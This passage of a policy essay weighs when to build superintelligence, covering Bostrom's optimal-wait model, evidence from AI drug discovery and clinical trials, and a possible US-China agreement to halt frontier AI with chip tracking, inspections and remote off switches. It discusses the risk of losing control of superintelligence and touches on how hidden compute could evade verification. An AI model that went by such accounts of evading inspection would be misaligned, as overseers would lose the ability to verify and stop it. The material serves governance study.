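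Another reader tested a mild version of this concern by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months without this sacrifice and 11 years with it, by which time the risk is about 6%. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years on average, instead of 1,120. The sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years in every case the reader tested.

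The best wait is longer still if the only goal is for humanity to survive, because ordinary deaths during the wait do not threaten the species. The formula then uses the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. If that chance were 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be about 38 years, and the risk at launch would be below 1%.

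### Killing some people so that others live longer

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader concluded that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, the simple model gives the same score to killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live that long. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous, but the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because the killing leaves survivors who could have children.

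Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out too much to show what is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing randomly chosen people and letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. Finally, the killing would leave some people with centuries of life and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

These replies give good reasons to treat the two cases differently. Those reasons concern killing, fairness and responsibility, so a calculation of life-years can't settle the question by itself. A more elaborate model doesn't remove the difficulty. When Bostrom adds discounting, better lives after success and some aversion to risk, the 50% example still ends in a launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

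Bostrom also assumes that a failed launch means a quick death. Some readers objected that people who controlled a superintelligence might use it to enslave everyone else, which could be worse than dying. That possibility would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom points out that his assumption may also be too pessimistic, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### Whether people would agree to it

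The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he would ask for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom also has no evidence that people would accept the much larger risks in his own tables.

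Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar problem with the surgery comparison. He said people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children makes the best wait longer but concern for aging parents makes it shorter, and that AI could help people understand the world. He agreed that a patient would normally make the final decision, and said an analysis of the tradeoffs could inform it.

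However, a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Delay also affects people without their consent, since a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for people who might die before the launch. This makes it harder to say what a fair procedure would be, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to a few developers.

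Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed while remaining able to say that he was only exploring one ethical view. Bostrom does state that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. But busy readers are most likely to remember his closing advice to move quickly toward AGI, which depends on leaving future generations out of the analysis.

Public opinion could also turn against waiting. A short LessWrong commentary, *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, predicts that promising medical results from AI will start a wider debate about rushing to superintelligence for the sake of health. It adds that Western politicians, who tend to be old, have a personal reason to hurry. Early success with limited AI could therefore make a pause less popular, even though in Bostrom's model a large fall in deaths is a reason to wait longer.

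## How much limited AI can improve health and incomes

Bostrom's doubts about medicine mostly concern delivery, which includes everything that has to happen after researchers discover a treatment, from testing and manufacturing it to getting it to the right patients. Patients need both discovery and delivery. AI has clearly sped up parts of discovery but has done much less for delivery so far.

### A drug that AI found

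Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually fills the lungs with scar tissue, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Software at the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine identified a little-explored protein as a target, then helped design a drug, rentosertib, to block it. Chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says the company's fastest projects went from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. After that stage, he told reporters, the company moves at the same pace as everyone else (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

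Developers test a drug in a few people in phase 1, mainly for safety, then look for signs that it works in phase 2 and measure its effect in a larger group in phase 3. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that in a small phase 2 trial, patients on the highest dose of rentosertib could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while the comparison group lost 20.3 mL. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first phase 3 patient had received a dose. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well.

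The phase 3 trial is quite traditional. About 320 patients at some 50 hospitals and clinics take either the drug or a placebo for a year, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The company's dates, as Proffitt gives them, imply this schedule:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From finding the target to the first phase 3 patient | Nearly 7 years |
| Recruiting the patients | 26 months |
| Treating the last ones and getting initial results | 13 months |
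| Preparing the application | 3 months |
| Review by regulators | 6 months |

Approval would come in September 2030, almost eleven years after the software found the target, and many people who have the disease today will die before then.

Other AI-found drugs have a mixed record. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, reports on a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of such drugs passed phase 1, compared with 40% to 65% of drugs generally. About 40% passed phase 2, which is normal. This may be because AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at identifying which protein causes a disease. If phase 1 success rose from 50% to 85% and nothing else changed, 1.7 times as many candidates would reach patients, but they would not arrive any sooner.

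PharmaVoice lists some of the failures. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond phase 1. Recursion, another leading company, cut back its program after disappointing results. But one of Recursion's remaining drugs reduced precancerous growths in the bowel by a median of 43% in three months in patients with an inherited condition that has no existing drug.

The first approval of a drug developed with AI may come well before rentosertib's. Takeda used AI-guided discovery to develop zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, according to Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results*, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is already reviewing it. The agency should decide in mid-March 2027, pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. In a direct comparison, the pill completely cleared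 the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, while a rival pill did so for 14%. The pill would improve many people's lives, but psoriasis kills few people, so it would hardly lengthen the best wait in Bostrom's model.

### Why smarter researchers would not make trials much shorter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks trials could go much faster. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he accepts that bureaucracy slows them down, but argues that a lot of the delay comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking.

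The statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many. If rentosertib's trial needed 80 patients instead of 320, and recruited them at the same pace, recruitment would take six or seven months and approval could come about a year and a half earlier.

The trial would still have to treat patients for a year, because doctors want to know whether the benefit lasts. Small trials also miss rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has less than an 8% chance of appearing at all among 80 people. So regulators might reasonably ask for more patients than it takes to show that an excellent drug works.

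Amodei's best example is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two months would have been enough. But vaccine trials get results quickly when an infection is spreading fast, while aging, as he acknowledges, plays out over decades. He hopes AI will produce better animal and cell experiments, or simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people. That would save a lot of time if it worked, and the evidence should appear in phase 2 results.

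Some of the delay is procedural. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could change that rule now, without AI. According to the paper, AI is likely to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, where experiments are slow. Manufacturing has a similar limit, since AI might design a better vaccine factory in a day but a construction crew still has to build it.

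### AI in the clinic

Some medical benefits don't depend on new drugs. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the basic care. Some clinical officers at Penda Health, a chain of clinics around Nairobi, use AI Consult, a program that checks their notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. One told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch an infant's heart defect, and that on any other day the child "would have just gone home".

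*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a first study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave.

A randomized trial then tested whether patients got better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated 23% lower odds of failure with AI. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

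The size of the trial explains part of this result. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients. But some details suggest the advice often didn't lead to better care. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the program's most serious warnings and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only about 20% and partly followed another 57%. The experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

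After a correct warning, someone still has to pay for the test. Across both groups, only about 5% of the patients clinicians identified as at risk of diabetes were tested, and about a fifth of those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment. The AI model was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A stronger model would presumably give better advice, but patients seem to have missed most of the potential benefit because of what happened after the advice was given. The AI cost four cents per patient, so its price wasn't the obstacle either.

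A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had clearer results, perhaps because AI took over part of a job instead of offering advice that people could ignore. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, called MASAI, AI sent low-risk scans to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women whom researchers randomly assigned to AI-supported or ordinary screening:

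| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row shows the main test, because cancers that appear between screenings tend to be aggressive. The researchers aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI and succeeded, though the apparent improvement could still be chance. The evidence that AI increased the share of cancers caught is stronger. AI also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and this matters because there aren't enough radiologists. Several Swedish regions have started using the method.

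Recruitment for MASAI began in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the final results came out in January 2026. Very limited AI can be useful, but finding out how useful can still take nearly five years. Neither trial has shown that AI reduces deaths. Penda's trial, with six deaths in total, was far too small to show this, and MASAI measured detection rather than deaths.

### Amodei's forecast, two years later

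Amodei made a much larger claim than these trials could support. He predicted that once "powerful AI" arrived, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in 5 to 10 years. He described this AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" who would work as biologists, choosing and designing experiments, directing lab robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods, as well as analyzing data that others had collected.

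Amodei observes that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once. Amodei concludes that AI could speed up the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. He doubts it could do so a hundredfold, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster.

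This is a good argument about discovery. The history of CRISPR shows that an important idea can sit unused for decades, and an AI that read the whole biological literature might well find others like it. He says less about delivery, where he relies mostly on the hope that better drugs will need shorter trials.

It is too early to judge the forecast. Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, and even then his 5 to 10 years would end between 2031 and 2036. Counting new drugs doesn't help much. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by October 9, but companies began working on most of those long before he wrote. The agency's records also don't show which drugs AI helped to find, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes.

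Rentosertib is a better check on Amodei's forecast, at least on how soon treatments would reach patients. At rentosertib's pace, a drug whose target AI identifies today would reach patients in about 2037, after Amodei's earliest window had closed. The laboratory advances he forecasts could happen on time and the resulting treatments could still reach patients late.

Amodei's forecast also concerns AI that a low capability ceiling would prohibit. Plan A allows roughly his "country of geniuses" in the mid-2030s, so its supporters can fairly cite the forecast, but people who want to stop near today's level can't. Amodei also attached a condition, describing his earlier essay in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as the dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks.

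### What has happened to incomes so far

The American economy is growing quickly, but AI's contribution is hard to see. Axios reported in November 2026 that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and that the government had raised its estimate partly because of business investment in AI. Building a data center adds to output whether or not the center ever makes anybody more productive. Output per hour of work is a better measure of productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

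In January, Amodei told the World Economic Forum that AI could raise economic growth to between 5% and 10% a year. But in February the economist Torsten Slok said that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", according to Fortune (2026). People once said much the same about computers, which didn't show up in productivity figures until the late 1990s. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as saying that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms. Cutting that to three to five years for AI would be a huge change.

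Slow adoption mostly strengthens the case for a long halt. If businesses need 20 years to learn how to use a technology, most of the value of today's models is still to come, and Kokotajlo's guess that these models would change the world about as much as the internet did looks reasonable. But slow adoption weakens the case for a short pause, which might end before most workers had noticed any benefit.

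Official output figures leave out much of what people get from free software. Stanford researchers estimated that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, and later raised the figure to $172 billion, or about $500 per person. In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 compares this estimate with how people respond when companies try to sell them AI, and thinks it is five to ten times too high, which would leave $50 to $100 per person. Even $500 would be welcome but wouldn't persuade many people to change their minds about a pause.

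### Why growth forecasts disagree

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, part of the company Amodei runs, produce nearly as wide a gap with a single model. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. The scenarios differ in how fast AI learns to do people's jobs, and neither is a prediction.

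If AI reduces the cost of 5% of all work by 30%, and everyone it displaces finds an equally useful job, total costs fall by 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. Over four years, that adds a little under 0.4% a year to output. If AI instead reduces the cost of 40% of all work by 80%, total costs fall by 32%. The same resources then produce 1/0.68 ≈ 1.47 times as much, which is growth of about 10% a year over the same four years. This calculation is much simpler than the model Jones and colleagues use, and it leaves out new investment, which would raise both figures.

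By the same arithmetic, a capability ceiling would limit growth. If AI did 40% of the work for free but people still had to do the other 60% as before, output would rise only to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times its old level. The economy would grow quickly while businesses adopted AI, and then the boost to growth would fade. Plan A's growth continues only because AI keeps taking over the remaining work, so we should not expect similar growth from a halt at today's level.

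Economists disagree about how much useful work the present kind of AI can do. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) compares the views of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. Acemoglu looked at the tasks that models were meant to perform and found it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", while Brynjolfsson sees the potential for massive ones. Acemoglu was writing in 2024, and AI can now do many more tasks, so his low estimate should carry less weight today. However, productivity figures are still weak, which supports his estimate.

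RAND, an American research institute, comes closest to modeling the choice an interim period involves. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AIs do tasks on their own at least as well as people and can copy themselves. The Agent World's workforce can therefore grow as Plan A's does. Today's agents do some jobs alone but still need people for many others, so a halt at today's level would probably produce more growth than a strict Tool World and far less than an Agent World.

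### Who would get the gains

Workers don't automatically gain when a country gets richer. If national income rose by 10% while workers' share of it fell from 50% to 45.5%, workers as a group would gain almost nothing. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may be the first year the share falls below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Still, anyone who promises higher living standards in return for patience has to explain how people who don't own stock in AI companies would benefit.

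Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because corruption and weak institutions can waste good advice. He gives income per person as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His best case for developing countries, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, has 10% yearly growth from better economic decisions and another 10% from the spread of new technology. The total of 20% is about twice what China managed at its best. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would reach the present American level in about 20 years, compared with 74 years at 5% growth.

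Better health care might reach poor countries sooner than high incomes do, since medical advice costs almost nothing to copy. The paper on the Kenyan trial cites an estimate that in poor and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached a clinic. Better decisions in those clinics could save many of these people, though the trial suggests that AI won't do this alone. Screening like Sweden's helps only where hospitals have the scanners and can treat the cancers they find.

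### What people would lose under a ceiling

There seems to be no careful published estimate of how much of AI's value would survive if its capabilities stopped improving, but it would probably be a lot. Businesses could still write better software around existing models, adapt them to particular jobs and reorganize work to suit them. The Swedish screening method needs only a radiology department that is willing to adopt it. Most of the near-term gains in office work, tutoring and routine medical advice probably also need only willing adopters, although wider use of autonomous agents would need better supervision than OpenAI's agents had in July.

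A halt wouldn't have to stop AI drug discovery either, because Scher and colleagues would let specialized systems continue to improve. People would mainly lose the general-purpose AI biologists Amodei describes and the very fast growth from AI doing most work. They wouldn't notice the medical loss for years, since most drugs that will reach patients before the mid-2030s are already in development. But if a ten-year halt delays an important discovery by ten years, patients will wait ten years longer for the cure.

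Other benefits require neither wider use of AI nor stronger AI. Kenyan patients at risk of diabetes needed a test, and lung patients need enough hospitals to run the trial of an existing drug. Governments could pay for both now. If the goal is to lower death rates soon enough to make a long pause acceptable, that money would probably achieve more in the first decade than raising the limit on AI capabilities.

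## What it would take to stop the race

No government can create an interim period by itself, though it can pay for clinical trials without consulting its rivals. A hospital's use of limited AI to read scans does not stop a company elsewhere from training something stronger, and the interim period lasts only while somebody prevents that. Most proposals rely on the United States and China to do this together, so much depends on whether each would want to keep such an agreement.

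### When each side would rather stop

Critics of a halt often say that neither the United States nor China would stop. In their view, America would fall behind if it stopped while China continued, and could win if it continued while China stopped. Racing looks better in both cases, and China can reason the same way, so both race even if both would have preferred a joint halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investments shortly after the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this example but argues that the critics are right only under certain conditions.

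In this model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both. Pausing removes that risk but slows a state down. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

The payoffs below come from a simplified version of this model, with two equally capable states and illustrative numbers. A safe victory has a payoff of 1, a safe defeat 0, and a catastrophe −C. When both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A state that pauses while its rival races still has a one in five chance of finishing first, in which case there is no catastrophe.

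| One state's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| It races | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

For example, a state that races alone finishes first 80% of the time. It wins safely in 85% of those cases, which adds 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The other 15% end in catastrophe, which subtracts 0.8 × 0.15 × C = 0.12C. Comparing the two rows in each column gives the best replies:

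| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1.5 and 7.5 | Pause | Race | Both pausing and both racing are stable |
| Above 7.5 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

Between 1.5 and 7.5, each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", and Katzke and Futerman think the real race fits it. An agreement then mainly has to reassure each side that the other will pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would still prefer to race even if it knew its rival had stopped, so the agreement would also have to reward restraint or punish racing.

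If leaders believe that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, C only has to exceed 1.5 for a pause to be the best reply to a pause, and almost anyone would consider human extinction more than 1.5 times as bad as victory is good. But if leaders think the risk is only 1%, C has to exceed 36.5. Governments that agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be can therefore still disagree about whether to stop.

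The full model also covers unequal rivals. A cautious leading state might pause while the weaker one races to overtake it. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly equal. Restraint is easier when the prize for winning is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about the technology also helps, because neither side can count on winning.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium look limited now, but they think those conditions are becoming more common as fear of losing control grows. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, surveys and polls. It is indirect at best, because the model depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, and a scientist's signature on a statement is weak evidence of that.

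### Who would have to join, and what they would limit

Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China, which could later admit other countries with leverage over AI. They want the council small so that its members can change the rules quickly, but they want nearly every country to join the agreement itself because they don't expect a halt by the two leaders alone to last. Alexander's account of Plan A on Astral Codex Ten instead describes including other countries as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since none of them can do much with AI. He may be right as long as the two powers control the supply of chips. If developers learned to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips, the other countries would matter much more.

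Negotiators would also have to decide whether to limit hardware, research or both. Scher and colleagues would restrict the size of training runs and some research, while Plan A lets hardware grow, slows progress in algorithms and makes research public. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued instead that only vetted researchers should see advanced AI research. Under this proposal, Chinese officials would work inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones.

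Another commenter pointed out that if those researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method, and either could use it secretly. The agreement would then hold only if each government was frightened enough to refrain even when its rival might not. In the simplified game, that requires C to be above 7.5 instead of 1.5, a much harder condition to meet. Publishing everything would avoid the secrecy but give everyone the same discovery.

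### Counting the chips

Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialized chips, so an agreement can start by tracking them. A few companies design the chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. A few factories make them, including TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China. Governments could order these factories to supply only licensed customers, and could send inspectors to check that they do.

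Some critics of Plan A called this a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares regulating AI chips to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and buyers would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. He guesses that chips would cost a few percent more and that the industry would become one of the most heavily regulated. Ordinary phones and laptops don't contain such chips, so they would be exempt unless people began making far more of them.

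The American government already has some of these powers. Alexander says that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, vouch for the physical security of the sites that would hold the chips, and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. These rules accompanied a decision to sell certain chips to China. They give information only to the American government, and a treaty would need both governments to have it. Still, the rules show that officials consider this kind of tracking practical.

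Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Most are in data centers, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records could help trace the rest. Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, intelligence work, checks on electricity use, whistleblower protections, and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it finds suspicious.

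Plan A estimates that such methods could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project derived this figure from a model and says it remains substantially uncertain about hidden projects. The model assumes that the United States enforces the agreement competently and that China starts preparing to hide chips a year before it begins. Under those assumptions, China could keep 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without clear detection (80% range). The 98.5% estimate, which leaves 1.5% of chips unlocated, is therefore near the cautious end of that range.

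The estimate is a share of the world's compute, not China's, though Alexander describes it as meaning that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be under inspection. If China owned a tenth of the world's AI compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own. The hidden project would be the same size however the share is expressed, but an American president who had promised voters that inspectors could see nearly all of China's chips would have promised too much. No government has tried such a count, so it could also be considerably less complete than the model suggests.

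### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the checking, which would reduce inspections and give owners more freedom to use the chips for safe purposes.

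Plan A would gather nearly all AI chips in licensed data centers, and China and the United States could inspect each other's. It eventually calls for cryptographic software on the chips that would let either country halt the chips at any time, with cruder off switches until that software is ready. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed.

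Engineers still have to build much of this. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that checking compliance in data centers appears possible within a few years of serious effort. Governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but others would need major investment.

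That effort could begin before any treaty. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends sharing hardware for testing, holding prize competitions, and building one fully verifiable data center. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes giving a team of professional attackers authority over the test plan and publishing the results, including the failures. Amodo compares the task to Project Vela, the American program that developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Starting early would cost little, and without that work, negotiators would have to rely mostly on guards and frequent visits if a crisis produced an agreement next year.

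Hardware checks would reveal little about whether a company's research was dangerous. A METR employee who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes how hard this was to learn even when companies cooperated. For METR's report on the risk of losing control of AI, investigators had to link every question to a specific danger. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could remove whatever they wanted before publication. A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

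Full transparency would solve most of this, which is why Plan A recommends it. But the writer thinks it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead, so expects a weaker system of outside auditors instead. The problem would probably be worse under a treaty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in METR's investigation voluntarily, and METR doesn't work for any of their rivals. A company would have stronger reasons to withhold information from inspectors who reported to a foreign government.

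### Making it worthwhile to join and stay

Limited AI can also help hold the agreement together, because countries could receive its benefits in return for restraint. Plan A offers other countries data centers on their territory, use of the AIs, and a share of the wealth that AI creates. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading company. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They also propose pressuring countries that refuse, through sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and disrupting superintelligence projects if necessary.

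Suppose each state in the simplified game receives such a benefit only while both pause. When C is 1, a benefit worth more than 0.06, or 6% of the value of victory, makes pausing the best response when the other state pauses. A state that did not mind a catastrophe at all would need more than 0.18. Limited AI therefore doesn't have to be nearly as valuable as winning the race. Promising the loser a share of the eventual gains also helps. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the prisoner's dilemma ends at C = 0.75 instead of 1.5.

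Whatever a country is offered for joining has to be something it would lose by leaving. A country that has learned to make a new drug keeps that knowledge, and nobody can take back downloaded model weights. New chips, dividend payments and access to models in monitored data centers are better inducements because the other parties can cut them off. But they also make the recipient dependent. A middle-sized country that had accepted inspections and given up its own AI program would have little recourse if Washington and Beijing later reduced its share.

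The United States and China would also want different things. Alexander thinks China might agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, but the United States would lose its lead under a tie. American leaders would more readily accept a pause that froze their lead, but China would have much less reason to comply. Benefit-sharing can't fully remove this conflict, though it would be easier to resolve if American leaders believed that their lead won't last or that racing is too dangerous even for the side that is ahead.

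### Where things stood in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and a fourth meeting was likely in Miami in December. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

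Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the talks include no commitment to slow AI development.

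The leaders' positions remained far apart. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, Xi had proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. Xi's language is friendlier to an agreement, but it isn't an offer to stop, because a government can oppose misuse and still build the most capable AI it can.

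BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI in Shenzhen and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It also reports that the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterward.

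These contacts resemble the confidence-building steps that Scher and colleagues propose as the start of a staged agreement. A working incident channel would give officials practice in telling a rival about their own failures, as they would have to do under any inspection system. But nothing the two governments have announced limits AI capabilities or lets inspectors into a data center. The chip dispute is a particular obstacle because each side would have to tell the other where its chips are while one side is trying to keep chips from the other.

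Axios reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Such doubts could eventually change what governments believe about the risk. However, slower releases might not slow the race, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

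The American public seems more willing to wait than its president. Roussel and colleagues cite polling from the Future of Life Institute, supported by a Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. These answers show support for a principle, but not how many voters would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centers or choose a candidate because of the issue. They also don't cover opinion in China.

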